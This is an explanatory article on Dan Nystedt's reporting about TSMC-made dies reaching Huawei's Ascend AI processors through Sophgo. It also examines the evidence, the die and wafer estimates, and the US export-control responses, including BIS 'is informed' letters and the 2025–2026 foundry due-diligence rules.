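# Dan Nystedt's reporting on TSMC-made dies in Huawei chips and the diversion of controlled chips

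## Who Dan Nystedt is and how he reports on chips

Dan Nystedt is a financial analyst in Taiwan who posts on X about semiconductors and Taiwan. He used to be a technology journalist, and many of his posts briefly summarize, in English, stories from the Taiwanese and international press. Since 2024 he has followed a story about Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs). US rules have barred the Chinese electronics company Huawei from buying TSMC's chips since 2020, but TSMC-made silicon turned up in Huawei's Ascend processors, which train and run AI models, after a Chinese firm called Sophgo placed orders with TSMC.

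Other people made that discovery. Nystedt passed on their findings and sometimes added his own conclusions, so anyone who follows the case through his posts needs to tell their findings from his conclusions.

### From the newsroom to an investment firm

Some of his journalism from the 2000s is still on IT World Canada's *Dan Nystedt* page. He covered Intel's decision to drop its "Intel Inside" slogan and Samsung's guilty plea in a US price-fixing case. His later stories there covered the business he writes about now. One was about three Taiwanese memory-chip makers that cut spending on new factories during a glut.

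He is now vice president of research at TriOrient Investments, which has invested in Asian markets since 2010. He lives in Taiwan and is fluent in Chinese, according to *Taiwan-Based Analyst Dan Nystedt Talks East-West Tech Tensions*, from the high-performance-computing news site insideHPC. His fluency matters because much of the news about Taiwan's chip suppliers appears first in Chinese, which few foreign investors can read.

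TriOrient's president, Chris Cottorone, described how the firm uses research in an interview, *Meet Chris Cottorone of TriOrient Investments* (Bergström, 2025). The founder of an investment research firm set up the fund around 2010 as a single-family office, a company that manages one family's money. Cottorone starts work at 3 a.m. and oversees a team that finishes its market reports by 7 a.m. He spends the rest of the day using the analysis on visits to companies the fund might invest in.

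So Nystedt's employer may own, or have considered buying, some of the companies he posts about. Cottorone named no holdings, and he said the office prefers preserving capital to chasing profit, which makes it less likely to trade quickly on a news item. This possible financial interest matters mostly when Nystedt goes beyond reporting what happened and judges what it means for a company.

### Relayed news and his own conclusions

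Nystedt usually marks a condensed story with the words "media report", meaning that a news outlet reported it and he is passing it on. In April 2025, for example, he posted a thread condensing an article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis about the CloudMatrix 384, a large Huawei computing system. SemiAnalysis argued that Huawei designs its Ascend 910C processor in China but relies heavily on foreign production, and that TSMC's factories had supplied most of the silicon for it and for the older 910B. Because the thread repeats SemiAnalysis's estimate, the article and the thread together count as only one piece of evidence.

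His May 2025 posts about chip-design software show the full range of his work, from copying out a statement to guessing at a motive. Engineers use this software, called electronic design automation (EDA), to lay out and check a chip before it is made. The three leading suppliers are Synopsys and Cadence in the United States and Siemens in Germany. In late May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, wrote to all three.

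Nystedt relayed Synopsys' statement of 29 May 2025. The company had just announced its quarterly results when it received a letter from BIS about new export restrictions related to China. Synopsys withdrew its financial forecasts for the quarter and the year and said it was assessing the effect. It named no product and gave no reason for the restrictions.

Nystedt quoted a shortened version of the BIS wording that gave the reason. A fuller version appears in a regulatory filing by Cadence, reproduced by the financial site TipRanks. On 23 May, BIS told Cadence that it needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer EDA software and technology in two categories of the US control list, 3D991 and 3E991. The requirement applied when any party to the deal was in China, or was a Chinese "military end user" anywhere in the world. BIS cited "an unacceptable risk of use in or diversion to" military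 purposes. A short quotation can easily omit the first, broader condition, under which even a civilian firm in Shanghai with no military business needed a licence.

That breadth was new for an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends to a single company to impose a licence requirement without publishing a rule. The letter binds the company like any other licence requirement. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis explained in *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) that BIS had traditionally used these letters for shipments to particular buyers or destinations, and was now treating China as a whole as a diversion risk. BIS had used such a letter in April 2025 against Nvidia's H20, an AI processor. Chinese customers could keep running the design software already installed on their premises, but the suppliers could no longer send them updates or patches.

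Nystedt reported the company's statement and the official wording, then added his own guess that Washington was responding to China's controls on rare earths. Manufacturers need these metals for magnets and electronics, and China dominates their supply. BIS had given a different reason, so in May he was basing the guess on timing and his sense of how the two governments were bargaining.

It held up well. Kirkland & Ellis wrote in June that the letters fitted a wider use of export controls as leverage in the rare-earth talks, and that the administration might withdraw them if relations improved. On 2 July, less than five weeks after the first letter, BIS sent Synopsys a second that immediately rescinded the restrictions. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025) tied the reversal to a deal in which both countries eased curbs on critical technologies.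 A Reuters story in the Oman Observer, *US lifts curbs for chip design software due to trade war truce* (2025), mentioned Chinese concessions over rare earths. CNN drew the most direct link, in a report carried by the Texas broadcaster KVIA that described the software cut-off as part of US retaliation for China's choking off of rare-earth exports. It said the United States would lift its curbs on design software, ethane and jet engines in exchange for China approving rare-earth exports.

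Only CNN's account bears directly on why BIS sent the letters. The terms of the deal are weaker evidence, because a government can trade away a control that it imposed for some other reason. Officials may also have believed in the military risk and chosen the timing because of rare earths. Still, a purely military purpose would not easily explain a ban that covered every customer in China and ended within weeks as part of a trade bargain. Nystedt was probably right, but the evidence came later. In May, his followers had documents to support the first two items but only his judgement for the third.

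### His views on Taiwan's chip industry

Nystedt also argues for his own views on chip policy. In a thread on X in October 2024, he argued that Taiwan did not steal the US chip industry, an accusation Donald Trump was making in his presidential campaign. In February 2025, when President Trump was threatening tariffs on imported semiconductors, Nystedt wrote in another thread that tariffs are nearly always the wrong tool for chips.

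The history of the smartphone gives the first claim some support. At the end of 2018, only Apple and Huawei were selling phones with processors of the most advanced generation then available. Both designed the processors themselves and paid TSMC to make them, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a 2023 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Apple kept the design work and chose its manufacturer, which doesn't fit the accusation of theft. The worry behind the accusation remains, though, because a country can hand over its manufacturing willingly and still regret depending on factories across an ocean.

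The same division of labour complicates tariffs. The importer pays the duty, and for many TSMC chips the American company that designed them bears at least part of the cost. Supporters of tariffs reply that this cost is intended, because it gives the designer a reason to have its chips made in the United States. Who is right depends on how fast new American factories could take over the work, and at what price. Nystedt's phrase "nearly always" allows for exceptions.

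Both positions suit Taiwan's chip industry, and Nystedt lives in Taiwan and works for an investor there. Cottorone told Bergström that any foreign professional in Taiwan becomes an unpaid, round-the-clock spokesperson for it back home. Readers can check Nystedt's accounts of documents about TSMC against the documents themselves, but his judgments of how TSMC behaved call for more caution.

He discussed US-China rivalry again in November 2025 as a guest on @HPCpodcast. The podcast directory Rephonic lists the episode as number 105, "Dan Nystedt on Chips, China, AI Tech". According to insideHPC, the conversation covered geopolitical tension from Taiwan's perspective, competition in chip manufacturing and AI, and the complexity of the global supply chain. He also discussed China's hold on rare earths, which he had made a guess about six months earlier.

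### Dies, foundries and the reach of US law

A finished processor is an assembly, so more than one company may have made its parts. A factory prints many copies of a circuit on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. In a later step called packaging, a manufacturer mounts one or more dies together, often beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supply them with data quickly.

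Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor has one main computing die. The 910C has two, each like the 910B's, and twice the memory, as the chip-analysis site XPU.pub explains in *Huawei Ascend 910*. A million computing dies would therefore be enough for a million 910Bs or half a million 910Cs, before any packaging losses. This means an estimate of dies and an estimate of processors can differ by a factor of two and still be consistent.

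Huawei designs its chips through a subsidiary, HiSilicon, and for years hired TSMC to make them. Its main alternative today is China's largest foundry, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). CSIS found that TSMC was mass-producing chips of the "7-nanometre" generation by 2018 and that SMIC was selling its own by July 2022. Since then, a 7-nanometre die in a Huawei product could have come from either foundry, and the name on the package doesn't show which. To find out, an analyst has to take the product apart and examine the silicon, which is called a teardown.

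TSMC is a Taiwanese company with its main factories in Taiwan, but it falls under US export law because advanced foundries everywhere rely on American chipmaking equipment and most designers of advanced chips use American software. The US government used that dependence to extend its legal reach over Huawei in stages.

In May 2019 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Huawei on its Entity List of organisations that may receive controlled goods only under licence. The original charge was that Huawei had sold technology to Iran in breach of US sanctions, then lied to investigators and destroyed evidence. Intel, Qualcomm and other American firms still sold Huawei many advanced chips, because they made those chips outside the United States, where the controls did not apply. Huawei also used American software to design replacements for US chips and had foreign foundries make them. Industry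 sources told CSIS that some American companies were losing sales to Huawei's own designs, and the listing had done nothing to stop this.

BIS responded in May 2020 by revising the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Foreign foundries could no longer use American equipment to make chips that Huawei or HiSilicon had designed. Huawei could still buy other companies' foreign-made chips, and it stockpiled them in huge quantities. In August 2020 BIS widened the rule to cover any chip produced with US technology and sold to Huawei, whoever had designed it.

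The damage to Huawei was severe but took time to appear. Its worldwide revenue fell by 28.5 percent between 2020 and 2021. In early 2023 it hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, compared with 240 million in 2019. American suppliers of design software have also been unable to renew Huawei's licences or send it updates since 2020, so the letters of May 2025 changed little for Huawei. They extended the same restrictions to the rest of China's chip designers for a few weeks.

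TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei when the rules tightened, Fortune (2024) reported, and the company says it has supplied nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020. The controls depend on who finally receives a chip, but a foundry deals with whoever places the order. A buyer that was not on the Entity List could send TSMC a design, pay for the wafers and pass the dies on to Huawei. In October 2024, TSMC found that chips it had made for another customer had reached Huawei, according to a Taiwanese official cited by Fortune.

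## How TSMC-made dies reached Huawei's processors

Most published accounts describe the same route. Huawei designed the Ascend 910B, which closely resembled the Ascend 910 that TSMC had made for it until 2020. Sophgo, which was not then on the Entity List, ordered chips of that design from TSMC. TSMC made the dies at 7 nanometres and shipped them to Sophgo. The dies then passed to Huawei, and a packaging company mounted them beside stacks of memory to make finished Ascend processors.

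The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. Analysts have examined finished processors, so it is well established that TSMC made the dies. Sophgo's order is known from anonymous sources, although several news organisations reported it and TSMC stopped shipping to the company. The transfer from Sophgo to Huawei is inferred from the match between what Sophgo ordered and what was found in Huawei's product. News reports cite no invoice or shipping record for it.

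### What the 2024 teardown could show

The Canadian firm TechInsights takes electronics apart and sells its findings to subscribers. It acquired a Huawei Atlas 300T A2, a card for training AI models, which it believed contained a 910B. Daily Mirror's *Huawei uses TSMC loophole to bypass US chip ban* dates TechInsights' report on the die to 9 October 2024. Until then, the press had described the 910B as an SMIC chip.

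Two foundries' "7-nanometre" processes can have different transistors, wiring and memory cells, and analysts can see the differences under a microscope. TSMC made the main die, which TechInsights matched to N7HPC, a version of TSMC's 7-nanometre process for high clock speeds, according to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*. The packaging looked like TSMC's method of placing the die and its memory side by side on a connecting layer of silicon, but the analysts suspected that a Chinese company had copied the method and done the packaging.

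Examining the die could not establish when TSMC made it or who had ordered it. *Surprise*, from heise online, listed three possibilities: Huawei was using chips it had stored since 2020, TSMC was still making them for Huawei directly or through a third party, or SMIC had learned to copy TSMC's technology very precisely. The third was the least likely, because TechInsights had already recognised SMIC's work in a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9000S.

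The dies might well have come from Huawei's old stock. Late in 2023, Huawei released a laptop with a TSMC chip from its stockpile, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024), and it wasn't clear whether Huawei had designed or ordered the 910B before the cut-off. A few days after that report, news of Sophgo's order made supply through a third party the best explanation.

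Huawei said it had not "produced any chips via TSMC" since the 2020 rules took effect and had "never launched the 910B chip". Both statements could be literally true, because an intermediary may have placed the order and Huawei had held no official launch for the 910B. But the 910B was on sale by 2023, when Baidu, the Chinese internet company, ordered more than 1,000 of them.

### Sophgo's order and its denial

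There are two accounts of how TSMC learned of the problem. According to the Daily Mirror, a Taiwanese official told Reuters that TechInsights had informed TSMC before publishing. Tom's Hardware wrote that similarities between the 910B and the older 910 triggered an alert in Taiwan. Both could be right, since TSMC had made the 910 and could compare the designs once it had a reason to look. The official cited by Fortune said TSMC discovered the problem on 11 October. Later that month, Reuters and the technology news site The Information named the customer as Sophgo.

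The case against Sophgo depends on how closely the two designs matched, and the reports differ. The Information's sources called them "similar", according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitmain, Co-Founder Deny Involvement in Reported US Probe on Huawei* (2024). Reuters described the chips as identical, according to a summary by TrendForce (2024), a Taiwanese research firm. A later Reuters report, in Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), said they "matched". An identical design would be close to conclusive, because two companies would not arrive at the same large AI processor by chance, but a merely similar one might have an innocent explanation, since Sophgo designed AI chips of its own.

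Micree Zhan founded Sophgo in April 2019. He had earlier co-founded Bitmain, the largest designer of bitcoin-mining chips and a TSMC customer. Asia Times found that Zhan chaired Sophgo and held 22 percent of it, while a company controlled by its senior executives held 33.1 percent. Sophgo had research centres in more than ten Chinese cities. It worked on general-purpose processors and AI chips, so an order for an AI chip would have fitted its business. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the US think tank RAND, told Reuters that TSMC should still have refused to make this one for a company headquartered in China, given the chip's design and the risk of diversion.

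In a statement on 27 October 2024, Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. It said it had always obeyed US export controls and had sent TSMC a detailed investigation report to prove it had no part in the matter. TheEnergyMag noted that Sophgo did not deny that TSMC had cut it off. Bitmain also denied involvement and threatened to sue media outlets that said otherwise.

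Bitmain depends on access to TSMC's advanced manufacturing, and heise online thought it unlikely to put that access at risk. This is a better defence of Bitmain than of Sophgo, a separate company whose executives held a larger stake than Zhan did.

Chinese media also reported older links to Huawei. In 2018 a Bitmain unit worked with Huawei on bitcoin wallets for its phones, and in 2019 Zhan hired a former Huawei employee, Li Qi, as Sophgo's legal representative. Li left in 2021. These links show that the companies knew each other, which is not unusual in China's technology industry, but neither has an evident connection to an order for AI chips.

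The US government put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, but the only public accounts of the order are anonymous, and none explains how the dies reached Huawei. Sophgo was probably involved, though nobody has proved it publicly. Other companies may also have taken part. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from March 2025, blames Huawei "shell companies" in the plural and doesn't name Sophgo, which had too many engineers to be a shell in the usual sense.

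### The 910C and TSMC's reply

In August 2025 TechInsights (2025) announced that it had completed its first analyses of the 910C. It found TSMC dies in several samples, along with an older generation of high-bandwidth memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that Huawei had used the die from the 2024 teardown, not a newer or more advanced one. That fits the 910C, which reuses the 910B's die. It also suggests that Huawei was drawing on a stockpile rather than a continuing supply. But dies of one design look alike whether TSMC made them early or late in the order, so readers have to rely on TSMC's statement for when these were made.

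The reply also covers only this die. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis article, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) said they believed Huawei was still using shell companies to have TSMC make other chips, including network switches and a data-centre processor. The two Ascend teardowns provide no evidence for or against this.

### Did TSMC or SMIC make the 910B?

Nystedt's CloudMatrix thread of 17 April 2025 gave his followers the strongest version of the TSMC account. It drew on a SemiAnalysis article, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), which attributed the "vast majority" of 910B and 910C chips to TSMC. The thread's call for faster US action also came from SemiAnalysis, not Nystedt.

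Patel and colleagues wrote that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained samples of both processors, and that every sample contained TSMC dies. They did not say how many samples there were or where they came from. If SMIC had made half the dies, finding only TSMC dies in a large number of samples would be very unlikely. But a few samples from the same batch would not rule out SMIC having made a sizeable share of the dies.

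Before the teardown, analysts had reasons to think SMIC had made the 910B. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared Huawei's technical documents and found that the 910B had 20 to 25 active computing cores, while the original 910 had 30 to 32. It suggested that defects or limited capacity at SMIC had forced the reduction. But CSET was relying on documents, and a low core count can't identify the manufacturer because chipmakers switch off faulty cores to save flawed dies from any foundry.

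The most direct challenge came in March 2025, after the first teardown, when Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* argued that SMIC made both the 910B and the 910C, that the 910C had only one computing die, and that the die Huawei had tricked TSMC into making was the original 910's.

The physical evidence contradicts this. TSMC made the original 910 on N7+, according to TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis*, while the die in the 910B came from N7HPC. The original was also smaller, at 456 mm² by CSET's figures, compared with CSIS's figure of 665.61 mm² for the 910B. The later teardown found TSMC silicon in the 910C as well. Tom's Hardware itself reported the SemiAnalysis finding a month later, in *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

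SMIC did make some of these dies. A source told CSIS that about 20 percent of the 910B dies on an SMIC wafer worked fully, or roughly 16 out of 80. CSIS put SMIC's 7-nanometre output at 20,000 wafers a month. At that yield, 2.9 million good dies would have taken about 181,000 wafers, or nine months of the line's entire output. SMIC also needed that line for Huawei's phone processors. It could have supplied a useful minority of Huawei's dies by early 2025 but would have struggled to match TSMC. "Vast majority" is therefore a reasonable description of TSMC's share up to April 2025, though the exact figure is unknown.

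### How many dies, and how many processors?

Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. Patel and colleagues put the number at 2.9 million and said Huawei had bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers through Sophgo. Heim estimated the number at nearly 3 million in Claims Journal.

These figures don't conflict, because "more than 2 million" is a minimum. Tom's Hardware changed it to a maximum by writing "as many as two million". Heim and SemiAnalysis published within about a week of each other, and neither showed how they reached the total. If they relied on the same source, their agreement is weaker evidence for the total.

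The SemiAnalysis figures can be checked against each other with a calculation from published estimates. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for 106 dies of 665 mm² with no waste. Rectangular dies leave unused space around the wafer's round edge, so the real number is about 80.

- If every die worked, 2.9 million dies would take 36,250 wafers. At $500 million, each wafer would cost about $13,800.
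- If 65 percent worked, each wafer would provide 52 good dies. Huawei would have needed about 55,800 wafers, at about $9,000 each.

TSMC doesn't publish its prices, but outside estimates for a 7-nanometre wafer in the early 2020s were roughly $9,000 to $10,000. At that price, the number of dies and the sum of money are consistent if we assume about two-thirds of the dies were usable. CSIS says only about 41.5 percent of Nvidia's graphics chips were free of defects when Nvidia moved to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2020, and the same rate here would imply an improbably low price of $5,700 per wafer. But the process had matured since then, and Huawei could use dies with some cores switched off. The two figures are plausible together, though both could still be wrong.

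Each 910C needs two dies, and industry sources told CSIS that only about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging. The table shows how many 910Cs Huawei could have made if it had used every die for them.

| Estimate | Dies | Wafers at 65% yield | 910Cs before packaging losses | 910Cs at 75% survival |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CSIS (minimum) | 2.0 million | 38,500 | 1.0 million | 750,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 2.9 million | 55,800 | 1.45 million | 1.09 million |

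In practice, Huawei used many of the dies in 910Bs. SemiAnalysis described its figure of 2.9 million dies as enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Those totals use every die, so they assume that none fail in packaging. At CSIS's survival rate, the number of 910Cs would fall to about 790,000.

Either total was large for China's market. Nvidia reportedly shipped China about 1 million H20s, the AI processor it designed for that market, in 2024. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, reportedly found that a 910C delivered about 60 percent of the performance of Nvidia's more powerful H100 when running a trained model and was unattractive for training new ones.

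### What the stock meant for Huawei's output

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. They called the TSMC dies a "die bank" and wrote that Huawei's output in both years would have been much lower without it.

Their numbers support this. With a quarter of 910Cs lost in packaging, the two years' shipments would have used at least 2.4 million dies. A stock of 2.9 million could have covered them all, and even CSIS's minimum of 2 million would have covered most of them. The stock thus gave SMIC about two years to improve its production before Huawei had to depend on it.

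SemiAnalysis expected the stock of TSMC dies to run out by about the middle of 2026. It forecast that SMIC would be able to make enough computing dies by then and that the shortage would be in memory, in which case more TSMC dies would not have helped Huawei much. China had acquired 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory from abroad, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Once those were gone, China's main memory maker, CXMT, could supply only enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026.

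Huawei planned to make more, about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, according to Bloomberg figures summarised by Particle News. Deployments suggest that the low forecast was too pessimistic. According to the technical reference page *Ascend 910*, Huawei had installed over 300 of its large 910C systems by September 2025 and over 1,000 a year later. Each system holds up to 384 processors, so the increase in this product alone could account for roughly 270,000 910Cs. Some of those may date from late 2025, before the expected memory shortage. The deployment figures also don't show who made the dies.

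Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 950, uses two computing dies of about 400 mm² each, down from about 665 mm² in the 910C, according to the research group Epoch AI, which expects the 950 to rely much more on SMIC. Huawei probably made the dies smaller to improve yield, the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random, this share is about *e*^(−*AD*), where *A* is the area of the die and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. At a defect rate that leaves 20 percent of 665 mm² dies working, about 38 percent of 400 mm² dies would work. Huawei could use the larger die while it had TSMC's, but most dies of that size made at SMIC would be defective.

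## How TSMC and governments responded

TSMC discovered on 11 October 2024 that its chips had reached Huawei. Before the story was public, it stopped shipping to the customer that had ordered them and notified the US and Taiwanese authorities. In November the US government stopped TSMC from supplying advanced AI chips to any customer in China, and in January 2025 it changed the rules for every foundry that makes advanced chips.

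### The halt in October 2024

TSMC told Taiwan's economic ministry about the incident without naming the customer. The ministry called it "an old client" that had worked with TSMC since before the 2020 cut-off for supplying Huawei, according to AFP's story in Fortune, *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024). Sophgo, which was founded in April 2019, only just fits that description.

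The Information first reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether TSMC had made chips for Huawei. On 22 October Bloomberg reported the teardown, and Reuters and the Financial Times reported that TSMC had notified Washington. The next day TSMC confirmed that it had contacted the Commerce Department and said it was not aware of being under investigation. On 26 October Reuters named Sophgo as the customer.

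SiliconANGLE's *TSMC notifies US of potential attempt to make Huawei chip* (2024) gives two accounts of what prompted TSMC's notice. The Financial Times wrote that TSMC had alerted US officials to an order for a processor resembling the Ascend 910B, while Reuters' sources said the notice followed TechInsights' teardown. The accounts differ on whether TSMC's own checks caught the problem or an outside laboratory had to point it out.

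The dates fit Reuters' account better. TechInsights dated its report 9 October, two days before TSMC stopped shipping. TSMC had already made at least 2 million dies of this design by then, so receiving an order can't by itself explain why it acted that week. The Financial Times may have been describing what TSMC found once it looked.

A source told the Financial Times that there was no suggestion that TSMC had acted maliciously. Another person expected the Commerce Department's investigation to be "related" to TSMC but not focused mainly on it. But in April 2025, Reuters reported that the department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo and that TSMC might have to pay a large penalty.

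### The November letter

In early November TSMC emailed its AI-chip customers in China to say it would stop shipping their 7-nanometre and more advanced chips on 11 November. The Chinese outlet ijiwei reported the emails, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly to Halt 7nm and Below Chip Shipments* (2024). Executives at several of the customers told Caixin Global that TSMC had given them no further details, as reported in *TSMC Suspends Shipments of More Advanced Chips to Mainland Clients, Sources Say* (2024).

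Reuters reported the reason on 10 November. The Commerce Department had sent TSMC an "is informed" letter, as it later did to suppliers of chip-design software. According to Evertiq's *US orders TSMC to halt shipments of advanced AI chips to China*, the letter covered chips bound for China that were made at 7 nanometres or finer and power AI accelerators and graphics processors. Li's *US directive halts TSMC's sub-7nm supply to China* described the limit as "sub-7nm". The other accounts are more likely to be right, because a limit of "sub-7nm", taken literally, would have excluded the 7-nanometre process that TSMC used for Huawei's dies.

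After the letter, TSMC no longer had to work out which of its Chinese customers might be buying for Huawei, because it needed a licence to supply any of them with such chips. Chinese AI-chip designers with no connection to Huawei also lost TSMC as a supplier. The letter bound only TSMC, so customers it turned away could try another foundry. Li's headline named Samsung and SMIC as possible alternatives.

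### Why BIS wrote a new rule for foundries

On 15 January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule that all advanced foundries had to follow from 31 January. It explained its reasons in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

Under US export controls, an AI chip above a certain performance level falls into category 3A090.a and needs a licence to go to China. But a customer can understate its design's performance. BIS noted that contracts may forbid the foundry from analysing the customer's design files, and that performance is hard to judge from those files anyway. If another company does the packaging, the foundry may never see the finished product.

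BIS had tried to deal with this in October 2023 by warning foundries that a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory probably needed a licence, whatever the customer said. By January 2025 BIS had concluded that some chips with fewer transistors also exceeded the performance limit. A customer could also order a die just under the threshold and have a packaging company build it into something more powerful.

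The new rule relies on criteria that a foundry or packager can check for itself. BIS presumes that any logic chip (one that processes data rather than storing it) made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or finer is a controlled AI processor for data centres. It presumes the same of any logic chip with non-planar transistors, which have a raised, three-dimensional structure. Many phone, television and car chips meet these criteria, so BIS provided three ways to overcome the presumption.

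| Way to overcome the presumption | What BIS requires | Would it work for Sophgo's order? |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted designer | BIS has approved the designer, or the designer is "authorized" because it is based in Taiwan or another listed country, has no Chinese parent and lets the foundry report on it to BIS | No, because Sophgo has its headquarters in China |
| Packaging by the foundry | The foundry packages the chip outside China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and vouches that it is below the transistor limit | No, because the finished processor has too many transistors |
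| Packaging by an approved company | A packager on BIS's list vouches that the chip is below the same limit | No, for the same reason |

BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek, and 24 packaging companies, including TSMC. No company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China can join either list.

The transistor limit is 30 billion for the whole package, so a designer can't avoid it by splitting a large processor into several small dies. For a package without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. To estimate the count, the foundry multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors that its manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre.

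### How the rule would treat an order like Sophgo's

The 910B's main die has an area of about 665 mm², so it would reach the limit of 30 billion transistors at a density of 45 million per square millimetre. Outside estimates of the density of TSMC's 7-nanometre process range from about 65 million in its faster versions to 91 million in its densest. At those densities, the die would have between 43 billion and 61 billion transistors, well over the limit.

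The lower figure is also below the 50 billion transistors given in BIS's 2023 warning. TSMC could therefore have followed that guidance without finding the die's transistor count suspicious, even after including the memory that another company would mount beside it.

Under the new rule, TSMC would have to presume that a 7-nanometre order from Sophgo was controlled. TechInsights suspected that a Chinese company had packaged the 910B, and TSMC can't overcome the presumption for bare dies sent to an unapproved packager, whatever their transistor count. TSMC would need a licence to ship the dies.

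Huawei's best chance of evading the controls would be to use a front company in Taiwan or another listed country that hid its Chinese ownership and posed as an authorized designer. BIS tried to make this harder by requiring foundries to send it quarterly reports on authorized designers. Foundries must also complete a form about warning signs, such as whether a buyer seems to be overpaying or has named a freight forwarder as the final destination. If a foundry answers "yes" and can't resolve the concern, it must investigate further. These checks still depend partly on what customers say about themselves, which is probably how TSMC was deceived.

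BIS planned to replace most of this self-declaration with its own vetting. From 13 April 2026, a designer would have kept authorized status only if it applied for approval, and then only for 180 days after applying. Shortly before that date, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed the deadline to 31 December, which kept the weaker check in place for another eight months. BIS said that companies needed more time to apply and that it needed more time to process applications.

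Some in Congress also doubted that the government was applying the rule. In August 2026, a House member called on the government to enforce it, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rule in November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives designers in places where AI chips require a licence, including China, fewer ways to overcome the presumption. A designer's parent company can count as well as its own location, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, 이형두 (2026) reported for South Korea's Electronic Times that BIS sharply cut back the approved-packager route to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through shell companies in third countries.

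That route had let Chinese designers keep ordering ordinary chips with transistor counts below the limit. According to Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, TSMC had reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers within days of the change, and the designers had to prove that their chips complied. The pause could affect chips for phones, televisions and cars. A rule that began with AI processors was disrupting trade in much less sensitive products because a foundry can't easily tell a harmless design from a disguised one.

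### Sophgo on the Entity List

On the day it announced the foundry rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Sophgo and 15 other organisations in China and Singapore to the Entity List. BIS wrote in its announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), that companies including Sophgo were "acting at the behest of Beijing" to help China make its own advanced chips. The announcement did not mention Huawei or accuse Sophgo of passing on dies.

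BIS also needs much less evidence to list a company than a court needs to convict one. A committee of US government departments can list a company by majority vote if there is "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company poses a significant risk to US security or foreign policy. Removing a company takes a unanimous vote. The timing suggests that the TSMC order influenced the decision, but the listing doesn't prove that Sophgo supplied Huawei.

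### The possible penalty for TSMC

In April 2025, two people familiar with the US investigation told Reuters that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle it. The Commerce Department had taken no public action against TSMC at the time, according to the Reuters report (Freifeld, 2025, *TSMC could face US$1 billion or more fine from US probe*). As of early December 2026, public reporting still showed no penalty, although some later accounts treat the amount as a fine the government had already imposed.

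The department usually begins by sending a company a "proposed charging letter", which sets out the alleged violations and how the department calculated the penalty. The company then has 30 days to respond. The government generally has five years from a violation to seek a civil penalty, so until October 2029 TSMC could face one over its last shipments to Sophgo.

The $1 billion figure for the possible fine came from a rule that allows fines of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, so it implies sales of at least $500 million. SemiAnalysis gave the same figure for what Huawei had spent on wafers through Sophgo. But SemiAnalysis published its figure about a week after the Reuters report and may have got it by halving the possible fine, so the match doesn't confirm either number.

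Companies that sold to Huawei have settled for much less than the maximum penalty. In 2023 BIS fined Seagate $300 million, about 27 percent of the value of the more than $1.1 billion in hard disk drives it had shipped to Huawei. Bosch agreed to pay $36 million, half the value of its $72 million in sales (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*). On $500 million of sales, those rates would give a penalty of roughly $136 million to $250 million. Reuters' sources may have been describing the most that TSMC could owe rather than what officials expected to collect.

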